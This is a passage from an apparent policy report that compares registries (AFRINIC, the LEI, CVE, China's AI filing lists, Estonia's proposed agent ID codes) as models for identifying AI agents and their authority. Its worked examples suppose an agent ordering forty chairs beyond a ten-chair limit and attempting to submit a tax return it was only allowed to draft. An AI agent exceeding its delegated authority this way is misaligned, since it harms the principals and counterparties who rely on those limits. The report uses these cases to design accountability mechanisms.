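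ICANN could do little about it. In June 2025 it asked the court to change the committee vetting candidates for a new board. The judge found that ICANN had no standing and criticised it for obstructing the election, according to Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC’s governance turmoil* (2025). Voting began that month, but the receiver halted it after a dispute over a ballot cast by power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another. ISPA (2025), the South African association of internet providers, reported that the receiver then annulled the election and obtained a new deadline of 30 September. Lindqvist (2025), ICANN's chief executive, warned AFRINIC's members that a power of attorney could hand over their other powers over the company as well as their vote.

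In July 2025, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that only a court-supervised handover could protect the networks that rely on the registry. The Mauritian government responded by making AFRINIC a "declared company", a status that allows the government to intervene in a company's affairs. *AfriNIC news* reproduces the official notice of the declaration.

Members finally elected a board in September 2025, but control of the registry is still in dispute. In March 2026, AFRINIC told members that the receiver had asked the court to release him, that Cloud Innovation had objected, and that there were further filings to invalidate the new directors' appointment. The receiver was still in place in August, when the board needed his consent to appoint Mike Silber as chief executive. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) says this shows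 how far AFRINIC still is from normal. Silber, a former ICANN director who also sits on the board of the .org registry, takes over on 1 January 2027.

In October 2026 Cloud Innovation's name appeared as a member on AFRINIC's entry in the Mauritian company register. A member in the company-law sense may vote and appoint directors, which someone who merely holds addresses may not do. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 to correct the register. AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as "simply a resource member", and its receiver has demanded the entry's removal.

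The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is also still open. In May 2026, the court allowed ICANN to join the case, according to AFRINIC (2026). CircleID reports that a hearing is expected in February 2027, citing an unnamed judge and other local sources, but no published order gives that date.

AFRINIC's weakness was that a dispute over one member's entries could put its bank accounts, its elections and its existence at risk. A lack of money did not cause the crisis, as AFRINIC reported revenue of about $6.3 million for 2025, mainly from members, and $20.4 million in cash. Cloud Innovation had good reason to want a court to review the revocation, since losing the addresses would also have disrupted its customers' networks. A narrower appeal could have protected those customers by freezing the disputed entries until a ruling, while the registry continued its other work.

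African networks could not easily leave AFRINIC for another region's registry. Addresses already in use kept working, because the machines that direct internet traffic do not need AFRINIC's approval for each message. The harm fell more on networks that needed new addresses or changes to their records.

Reforms are under way, though each shifts power to someone else. CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* welcomes a proposed new constitution, provided it restrains AFRINIC's own administrators as well as outsiders. Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, has proposed a council of state regulators above the registry. ICANN's 2001 policy for recognising regional registries has no procedure for withdrawing recognition from one that fails, and the registries have been drafting a replacement that includes one.

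### Company codes

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and trading partners struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed what to whom, partly because the subsidiaries had different names in different databases. The G20 governments backed a single worldwide code, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, began coordinating it in 2014.

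GLEIF sells codes to companies through around 40 accredited issuers, which include stock exchanges, business registers and private firms. An issuer checks an applicant's details against an official source, such as a national company register, then publishes the code with the organisation's name, address and, where available, its parent companies. Anyone can search the data for free. The issuers compete on price, typically charging some tens of dollars a year, and pay GLEIF a fee for each code they manage. A committee of financial regulators and central banks from dozens of countries oversees GLEIF and can require changes in the public interest.

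This division of labour deals with the .org problem better than ICANN's does. A company that dislikes its issuer can move to another and keep the same code, and if an issuer closes, GLEIF can transfer its entries. Anyone who spots an error can challenge the entry through GLEIF for free, and the issuer has to investigate. GLEIF is still a single point of control, but it has no shareholders, and the regulators who oversee it need accurate data for their own work.

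About 3 million entities had a code by late 2025, a small share of the world's companies. The growth has come mostly from legal requirements. Since 2018, for example, European investment firms have been unable to carry out many trades for a corporate client that has no LEI. Few companies outside finance have seen a reason to get one voluntarily.

Rules that require companies to have codes have worked less well for keeping entries up to date. The company is supposed to pay a renewal fee every year for the issuer to recheck its details. In recent years more than a third of the codes due for renewal have lapsed. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but its address or ownership may be out of date. Many rules require a company to have a code when it trades but not to renew it afterwards, so a company that needed one for a single transaction saves money by letting it lapse, even though this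 makes the entry less reliable for others who look it up.

Anyone can copy an LEI, so in 2022 GLEIF launched a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). Specialised issuers authorised by GLEIF check that an organisation has a current LEI and that the applicants represent it, then give the organisation a signed credential. Further credentials can state a named person's role there, such as finance director or purchasing clerk. Anyone shown a credential can trace the signatures back to GLEIF.

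GLEIF now wants to use this system for AI agents. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, names it among the organisations trying to close the gap between knowing an agent's identity and knowing its authority. In such a scheme the chain of signatures gets one more link:

1. GLEIF authorises an issuer.
2. The issuer signs a credential for a furniture wholesaler.
3. A further credential confirms that a particular employee may place orders for the wholesaler.
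4. The employee signs a credential for an agent, which names the agent's public key and sets a limit of ten chairs.

A supplier that received an order for forty could see that the agent had exceeded its limit, and would know which company to call. If the employee left, the wholesaler could cancel the employee's credential, which would also end the agent's authority. The method suits business purchases but would be less help with a private customer's shopping assistant, because the LEI covers organisations and, in some countries, people acting in business, but not ordinary consumers. An LEI could still identify the company that deployed the assistant.

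The renewal problem would also matter more. An out-of-date address in a financial report is a nuisance, but if a company's LEI lapsed, its agents' credentials could fail the check. That might give companies a reason to renew, but it would also mean that a missed annual fee could stop a company's automated orders.

### The list of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the logging program Log4j that exposed servers around the world in late 2021. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, started the list in 1999 and still operates it. Several hundred software makers, security firms and national agencies assign the numbers, mostly for flaws in their own products. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure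 Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE, and users pay nothing.

On 15 April 2025 a letter became public in which MITRE warned the list's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it by 11 months just before the deadline, and later said that contract administration had caused the problem and that the money had always been available. Old records would have survived in public copies, but the body that coordinates new ones could still have stopped work at a day's notice because of one office's paperwork. O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that many experts concluded the programme had become a single point of failure.

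Alternatives appeared within weeks.

| Alternative | Who is behind it | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | A non-profit formed by members of the CVE board | Would run the existing list with money from several sources |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Gives flaws its own numbers and links them to CVE numbers |
| GCVE | Luxembourg's computer emergency centre | Lets independent organisations assign numbers without central approval |

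An EU law of 2022 had already required the European database, so it was not a reaction to the scare, although the timing made it look like a backup. All three cases show that leaving a registry is easier when its data is open, because a successor can copy the records. But the successor cannot copy the habit of using one set of numbers. If two lists number the same flaw separately, a security team has to match the entries, and a mistake can leave a machine unpatched.

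None of the newcomers has displaced the original. According to the security company runZero, CISA currently sponsors the list and MITRE effectively runs it. A proposed amendment to the annual US defence bill would give CISA legal authority to operate the list and would create a formal governing board. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presents the amendment as a response to the contracting failure. In *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA officials warn against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt. A law would make an accidental lapse less likely, but Congress would still have to provide the money, and the list would depend even more on one government.

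The workload has grown sharply because AI tools now find many of the flaws. O'Flaherty reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA's plan, published that month, promises changes to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and records. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts doubted the plan would be enough, because it did not settle how to identify the affected software and CISA had not released the baseline figures for judging improvement.

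Appeals are a weak point here too. In 2023 an anonymous reporter obtained a CVE number for an old, harmless bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and a US government database initially rated it as critical. The developers asked MITRE to withdraw the entry, but MITRE only marked it as disputed. In early 2024 the curl project became a numbering authority itself so it could decide on future reports about its own code. This stopped the nuisance reports, but a software maker now judges complaints about its own product, as most numbering authorities do.

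### Where AI agents differ

All of these registries list things that are slow or costly to create. Someone has to found a company or discover a flaw, and IPv4 addresses are so scarce that a company will spend years in court over them. A deployer can create agents and their identifiers at almost no cost, so nobody has much reason to hoard identifiers, and a flood of new entries is more likely. Moltbook, where agents far outnumbered the people traced behind them, had about half as many accounts as there are entities with an LEI. Charging a fee for each entry, as ICANN and GLEIF do, would discourage flooding but make it expensive to number every session. Without fees, the operator would need money from elsewhere, as CVE does.

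Agents may also finish their work before any of the older procedures could begin. A trademark owner who wants to take over an infringing domain name normally waits about two months for an arbitrator's decision, and an LEI comes up for review once a year. An agent that places a wrong order and shuts down 20 seconds later is gone before anyone can suspend it, so the useful penalties are those on the deployer. But if a registry mistakenly removes an honest owner's long-running agent, thousands of transactions could stop within an hour, and a two-month appeal would be worthless.

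Change is harder for a registry to deal with than speed. A CVE entry describes a flaw in particular versions of a program, which do not change. A company keeps its LEI when it moves office because the law treats it as the same company. There is no settled rule for whether an agent is still the same agent after its deployer replaces its model or its memory fills with new instructions, and a safety test recorded in its entry may no longer apply the next day. The methods of the older registries therefore suit the companies that deploy agents better than the agents themselves. Some of the open directories now being built make use of this by listing agents under their deployers' domain names, which leaves each deployer to keep track of its own copies.

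## China's filing system for algorithms, AI services and agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, already runs a compulsory registry of AI products that makes the company behind each product responsible for it. The CAC began in 2022 with the algorithms that decide what people see online and added chatbots and other generative AI in 2023. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies published plans to register AI agents too.

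### Three procedures

China has three procedures that English-language reports tend to call "registration". Two are filings (*bei'an* in Chinese) and the third is a lighter registration (*dengji*). All three apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase from older rules for forums and social media. It covers almost any service through which people share views or that could prompt them to act together.

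Algorithm filing began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which rank posts, videos and products. According to the Guangzhou industry bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service, so the algorithm may already be in use when the regulator learns of it. In 2023 the CAC extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, voices or video. It lists those filings separately, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records the fifth batch in April 2024.

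The generative AI filing is stricter. It is based on the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued jointly. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as the older algorithm filing, as the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*. One chatbot can therefore appear on two lists. The Guangzhou guide calls the newer procedure a filing for "going online", and companies normally complete it before they launch.

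Local registration is for companies that build on someone else's model. If a company's application calls a filed model through an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another's), the company registers with the local internet office and does not need national approval.

### How a product gets its number

Cainiao, the logistics arm of the technology group Alibaba, has filed a model under the number ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. The entry appears in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the published lists as of April 2025. The number spells out the province, the name ("Cainiao logistics large model") and what looks like a date. A company with a similar product would get its number as follows:

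1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, then writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment and other documents to the internet office of its province. Shanghai's office published its procedure in April 2024, as Mok (2024) notes in *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*.
3. The provincial office passes the application up to the CAC.
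4. If the CAC accepts it, it assigns a number and adds the service to the public list.
5. The company displays the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

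Suppose a furniture retailer then builds a shopping assistant on the filed model. The retailer registers with its local office and must tell customers which model the assistant uses. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026) repeats this duty for every application already online. Customers in China can therefore learn which model an agent uses, which makers of agents elsewhere often don't disclose. But the disclosure identifies only the product. If the assistant ordered forty chairs instead of four, the supplier could use the displayed number to find out which company to call, but not to tell one customer's session from another's. The displayed text also has no signature, so an unfiled app could copy a filed app's number, and a customer would notice only by comparing names with the list.

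The entries also seem to be rarely updated. Providers must report changes and cancel filings for services they withdraw, yet the CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026. Developers usually update their models several times a year, so most updates either do not count as changes or go unreported. Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026) put the total at the end of August at 1,112. The CAC then added the 133 new filings of the next two months to reach 1,245, and subtracted nothing. This total is therefore best read as the number of filings ever completed, and it is unclear how many of those services still run.

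### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

The first public entries gave outsiders very little information. In August 2022 the CAC released 30 algorithm filings from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, most of them a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, give the example of "hot search" on the social network Weibo. According to its entry, the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

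Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual for companies, which anyone could download from the registry's website. Its screenshots showed a form where companies entered the name and source of every data set used in training, whether open-source or built by the company, and stated whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Companies also had to upload a security self-assessment. The manual mentioned further pages on "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but did not show them. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing did not give the government the code itself, contrary to what some observers had assumed.

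The Guangzhou guide shows the same split from the applicant's side. An algorithm filing consists of a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its security responsibilities, the self-assessment, and a separate text for publication, which the company writes itself.

The public gets even less information about generative AI. According to DataGuidance's *China*, a note on the list's first release in April 2024, the list gives each model's name, company, region and filing number. The list does not describe how the model works.

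The regulator now asks for far more than it did in 2022. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed instructions for the assessment. A national standard replaced them in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, staff had to check at least 4,000 random items of training data by hand, and 96% had to be acceptable. They then put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of the answers had to pass. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it was supposed to answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The 5% limit prevented a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political.

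The committee listed 31 risks for these tests to cover. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and starts with incitement to subvert state power. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets, and harm to people's privacy or health. So the CAC now receives test results as well as descriptions, but the company runs the tests, and the public sees none of the results.

### What the lists have shown so far

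The system grew faster in the first ten months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The latest figures come from the CAC's notice. The earlier ones come from its previous notices, as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Complete Filing by 30 June* (2026).

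| By the end of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations have outpaced national filings since July 2026, which suggests that more companies now build on existing models instead of filing their own. The latest batch of filings also includes new kinds of product, with three services that run on the phone itself and one that offers humanlike companionship or conversation. Extending a service to other devices can require another filing. Apple completed one in November 2026 to bring Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026).

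Because the lists are public, outsiders can analyse them. Trivium China, a research firm, counted 3,739 tools across two of them, with 3,234 on the synthetic-media list and 505 on the generative AI list. After a rough adjustment for subsidiaries, the tools belonged to about 2,000 companies. Five regions, led by Beijing and Guangdong, accounted for nearly 80% of the entries. Organisations with ties to the state filed about 22% of the entries, and foreign companies filed 0.5%. Excluding general-purpose tools, health and education had the most entries.

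The exercise also showed that an entry is a poor guide to a product's importance. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, while DeepSeek, whose model had surprised the industry a few months earlier, had three. The names of 971 tools included the words "large model". The analyst suspected that most of these were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models but could not check, because the entries do not name the underlying model. Several other findings came from data the analyst had added. DeepSeek's model assigned each tool to an industry, with a human check of 500 entries, and automated searches of company databases identified the state-linked owners. Trivium warns of errors in both the industry labels and the ownership results.

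Investors and journalists can still use the list to find out who is in the market, but someone worried about a particular product can learn from it only that the product passed.

### The plan for agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an English translation. The Opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. Three of their many proposals concern registries.

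The agencies want to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms" that would give agents digital identities and let others search for them. An agent's entry would include much more than the generative AI list does. It would declare what the agent can do and give its developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses and any certificates of compliance.

Supervision would depend on what an agent is used for. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulator would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. Makers of agents for entertainment or office work would assess themselves, report information and follow the rules of the platforms that distribute them. Geopolitechs expects agents for finance, medical diagnosis, courts and government approvals to face the stricter rules, although the agencies have not published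 a list.

The Opinions also call for a credit evaluation scheme that would rate the companies that develop and distribute agents, not the agents or their users. Industry organisations would run the scheme, and companies would join voluntarily. They would get bad marks for misusing the technology, pushing people into purchases, advertising falsely or hiding defects.

Accounts of the agent document's legal force differ. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's website, calls it "guidelines". The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes it and two other documents as new rules for the industry. One of the other two, on humanlike AI, is a set of formal measures that took effect in July 2026. Geopolitechs calls the agent document a policy framework but also writes that companies in sensitive sectors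 "will face" filing requirements.

The Implementation Opinions alone cannot make it an offence to run an unregistered agent, because under the Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and rules can create penalties. Opinions rank below rules in Chinese law and set out policy. The generative AI measures of 2023, by contrast, are a departmental rule, which the heads of seven agencies signed as a numbered order with a date of entry into force. Where the Opinions mention filing and recalls, they refer to existing laws and standards as the basis. Elsewhere, their verbs are mostly "explore", "encourage" and "guide". In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the CAC presents the document as a way of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

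Companies still have reason to pay attention, because the CAC approves their generative AI filings and an agent that generates text for the public can already fall under the 2023 measures. Binding rules may also follow. The Opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and the planning agency talked in July about speeding up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026).

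### Several platforms at once

The first working part of the plan was GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven national standards on connecting agents. The Z marks them as voluntary guidance. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, says the aim is to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. One of the seven defines an identity code for each agent, and others cover how agents describe their abilities, find one another and use tools. By late July the scheme's organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *Issuing ID Cards to AI* (2026).

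At a conference in early July, Han Xia, a senior adviser at the industry ministry, listed the lack of unified standards for identifiers and protocols among the field's unsolved problems. Zhu (2026), in *The Internet of Agents Moves from Concept to Reality*, also reports that Wang Zhiqin, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), considered the technology, standards and business models all still exploratory.

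Two state institutes each opened a system in October. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, began trial operation of an "agent identifier and identity network" and invited companies, universities and individual developers to apply. The network uses centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere to register identifiers, verify identities and help agents find one another, according to the Securities Times' *CAICT's Agent Identifier and Identity Network Opens to the Public*.

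The other institute was the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain and belongs to the CAC. CNNIC and Alibaba's cloud company launched a platform called the AI Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). According to IT168's *Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC Launch China's First Trust Infrastructure Platform for Agents* (2026), ATI ties each agent to a domain name, checks it with two certificates and records the registration in a transparency log. To connect, two agents look each other up, verify each other's certificates and open an encrypted connection. The research arms of China's three big telecom companies take part in the platform.

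A month later, speakers at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen announced an "agent identity registration and resolution platform" and an eight-point pledge of good conduct for the industry. *The Intelligent Internet Lets Agents Both Connect and Trust* (Cui, 2026) does not name the platform's operator. The platform may be one of the October systems under a new name, or it may be an additional system.

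China has a single powerful internet regulator but at least two registries for agents, run by institutes under different ministries, so fragmentation evidently does not require a free market. CNNIC's registry builds on domain names, while the national standard gives each agent a code. It is unclear from the two announcements whether a company on one system could verify an agent from the other. All of this is only weeks old, and the state could order the systems to merge more easily than rival companies could agree to merge theirs.

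The early design choices also limit what an agent's identity can cover. According to *My agents*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to its registration service, registrants first prove their identity and their control of a domain name. They then fill in a form by hand, because the service does not let software register agents in real time. This process works for a retailer with one shopping assistant, but it would not work for an agent that starts twenty sub-agents in a second, each of which would need its own number under the proposals of Chan and colleagues.

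The engineer Wu Hequan said at Wuzhen that officials will struggle to supervise agents and decide who is responsible, because an agent, unlike an ordinary app, keeps learning and changing and may call on other agents. The filing system already handles chatbot updates poorly, and chatbots change less often than agents.

### Knowledge, leverage and censorship

Sheehan and Du made a modest case for the registry in 2022. They argued that before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that even a bare list of important algorithms would show the CAC where it lacked information and give it a framework for further demands. They compared this with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders often called futile before the government learned enough about the industry to tighten control.

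Later events support the claim about further demands, which the CAC has made without having to find the companies again each time. The original form, with a self-assessment of unknown depth, has become a pre-launch review with numerical tests. The CAC has also extended the system to phones and humanlike companions, and may soon extend it to agents in hospitals and banks.

China's filing system also has leverage over providers, much of it through intermediaries such as app stores. In July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. Xie and Zhao quote its explanation that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. A registry with this backing avoids the weakness of voluntary agent ID schemes, which depend on the goodwill of those they list.

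Many AI products in China seem to have been reaching the public without a filing number. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. At the time, the two generative AI lists had fewer than 2,000 entries between them. The comparison is rough, because some of the 14,000 products may have broken rules unrelated to filing, and a few may have been on the lists.

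It is harder to show that the CAC understands what it collects. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. That was before the current tests, and the CAC has had years to recruit since. But the tests mostly measure whether a model gives acceptable answers, which an official can judge without knowing how the model works.

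This fits the view that the system exists mainly to control content. Filing depends on a service's influence on the public, regardless of the danger it poses to life or property. Trivium found ten tools for pet owners on the lists. An AI system that helps run a power station falls outside the generative AI measures if nobody outside the company uses it. The agent Opinions would partly correct this by making filing depend on what an agent does, so a system in a sensitive sector could require filing even if it never interacted with the public.

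Officials' discretion makes the system hard to assess from outside. The CAC announces which services have passed, but its notices omit how many applications failed or are still waiting, and why. A company therefore has few precedents to cite if it disagrees with an official. One-to-one guidance speeds up the process, but it also means officials and applicants settle the terms in private.

Local governments have their own interest in getting services filed. Beijing had filed 325 services by late October 2026, according to Qianlong's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), about a quarter of the national total. The city treats such figures as an achievement, as shown by the title of the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The provincial offices that screen applications therefore belong to governments that want the applicants to succeed. When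 the applicant is a state newspaper or a state-owned company, one part of the state is vetting another. Capture would involve no outside buyer, unlike in the .org case, but the registry could still come to serve its operator's interests over the public's.

On balance, filing has given the Chinese state a good list of the companies that offer AI to the public and a strong hold over those that want to stay in app stores. There is only weak evidence that officials have learned much from it about how the systems behave after launch, since the companies supply the assessments and few entries ever change. Another government could copy the list of providers and the duty to name the model in use without copying the political tests. Enforcement would be harder to copy if that government's app stores and courts did not readily comply with the regulator.

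## Estonia's plan for a state register of agent codes

Estonia wants to start from the person an agent works for, rather than from the company behind a product as China's lists do. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal from Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up, to give AI agents official digital identities. Michal called this an "AI personal identification code" in a post reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) states that the aim is to let AI act for people, companies and organisations within clear limits that others can verify. For example, an owner could let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments only below a certain sum.

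AI agents would get separate numbers so that people no longer have to hand an agent their whole digital identity, according to Stan (2026) in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*. At present, someone can log in to a government portal and let an agent take over. The agent can then do whatever its user can do, and the portal's records show only the user.

### Personal codes and mandates

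Every resident of Estonia has a personal code of eleven digits. The first digit gives the person's sex and century of birth, the next six give the date of birth, and the rest are a serial number and a check digit. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under this code. When two of their systems exchange data over X-Road, the network that connects them, both use the code to identify the person.

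Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes the code as "an address, not a lock". It appears on invoices and class lists, and someone who copies it gains nothing, because logging in or signing a document requires an ID card or a phone-based equivalent (Mobile-ID or Smart-ID), together with a PIN. Estonia avoids the weakness of a bare agent number by keeping the identifier separate from the proof of identity.

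The same codes let people delegate powers. A mandate records who grants a power, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The person granting the power often signs the mandate digitally. An accountant who files a client's taxes logs in as herself and uses the rights the client has given her. Parents can see their children's prescriptions in a similar way. The tax authority alone lists more than 190 separate permissions.

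Many of these mandates are still in separate systems. A draft law of June 2024, the *Act Amending the Public Information Act and the Language Act* (2024), would have made a central system for managing them part of the state's shared infrastructure. The state's Pääsuke service now checks who may represent whom, but only for the public services connected to it.

Ilves argues that software can already do much of an accountant's work and lacks only the accountant's official status in this system. When an accountant logs in, the tax authority knows that she is not the client, what the client has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. It has none of this information when an agent does the same work through the client's login.

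### A tax return prepared by an agent

Suppose Mari, who owns a small furniture shop, wants an agent to prepare her personal income tax return. The shop's accountant already has a mandate. Under the design Ilves describes, the agent's mandate would be another row in the same kind of table as the accountant's.

| Who grants it | Who receives it | What it covers | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop (company registry code) | The accountant (personal code) | Preparing and filing the shop's VAT returns | Cancelled |
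| Mari (personal code) | Mari's agent (agent code) | Viewing her income data and preparing her return | 30 April |

The return would then go through these steps:

1. Mari logs in with her ID card and asks for an agent code. The register links the new code to her personal code.
2. She grants the mandate in the second row. It lets the agent read and prepare, but not submit.
3. The agent connects to the tax authority's system, gives its code and proves that the code belongs to it.
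4. The system finds the mandate and shows the agent Mari's salary and the tax already paid on it.
5. The agent adds the rent from a flat that Mari lets out and saves a draft. The log records that the agent did this on Mari's behalf.
6. If the agent tries to submit the return, the system refuses. Mari checks the draft and submits it under her own identity.

If the agent got the rent wrong, the log would show that it prepared the return and that Mari approved it. She could also cancel the mandate at any time without changing her own login.

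Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on steps 3 to 6 in a separate project for public services. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* distinguishes between reading information, taking an action, and giving an approval or signature. Permission to do one should not imply permission to do the next. Signing is the hardest to delegate, because under EU law only a human being can be the signatory of an electronic signature.

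### One code for many agents, or one agent each

The design that Ilves set out in August was his personal account of a public discussion. It would give each person a "linked machine identity" in the same format as a personal code but beginning with 9, which no person's code does. The state would keep these codes in a separate register. Ilves calls the code a digital twin of its owner, who can attach one or more agents to it. The code would not stand for any particular program.

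He credits the reasoning to Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer. Kotka observed that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day, and that this person needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them. The owner can also change the software as often as they like and keep the same identifying code, which avoids having to decide whether an updated agent is still the same agent.

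The ministry's draft law became narrower over time. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the initial plan allowed both people and companies to register agents, and each person could register several. By late October, the draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each. The government would see how this worked before going further.

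How much this differs from the August design depends on what "one agent" means. If it means one code per person, Mari could assign the code to whatever software she was using at the time, much as Ilves and Kotka suggest. The tax authority could then tell her tax agent from her shopping agent only by their mandates. If it means one registered program, she would have to choose which of the two to register, and would presumably need to update the register whenever she switched products.

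Excluding companies matters more for the plan's usefulness. In his announcement, Michal had promised codes for agents that act for companies, and bookkeeping is the obvious job for them. Under the narrower rule, Mari's agent could prepare her own tax return, but her shop could not register an agent for its VAT. Starting with individuals limits the damage if the system has a flaw, but the first users will mostly be people with no IT staff to help them.

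### Cybernetica's objections

The ministry sent the draft out in October and allowed 12 days for comment. Delovye Vedomosti's *Economy Minister Wants to Speed Up the Law on AI Agents* (2026) reports criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers, while the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, wanted to move faster. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline. The other ministries did not comment.

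The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It said the law could be dangerous if passed unchanged and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs ways to prove who it is and to sign that are about as strong as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. This is step 3 in the tax example. If the agent only has to state its number, anyone who has seen the number can pose as Mari's agent, and the register will confirm that the number is genuine.

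Ansper also warns about an agent that has its own login, but a weak one. Mari's ID card keeps its keys on a chip and needs her PIN. Her agent may run overnight on a rented server, so its key has to be stored where the software can use it without her. If she had given the agent wide powers to save herself trouble, an attacker who copied that key could read her records and file documents in her name without her card or PIN. Ansper concludes that a weak agent identity with broad authority could lower the security of the whole system.

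Cybernetica has a commercial interest in this, since it developed the technology behind Smart-ID and could expect to sell something similar for agents. Its argument still follows from the principle behind Estonia's existing system, which is that the number is public and security doesn't depend on keeping it secret.

Narrow mandates would reduce the danger. A thief who stole the key in the tax example could read Mari's income and spoil her draft, but could not submit it. This protection depends on people choosing narrow mandates, though, and few will study 190 permissions before asking an agent for help. A service could set narrow limits by default or refuse to let agents hold certain powers.

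### The replies from Vahtras and Ilves

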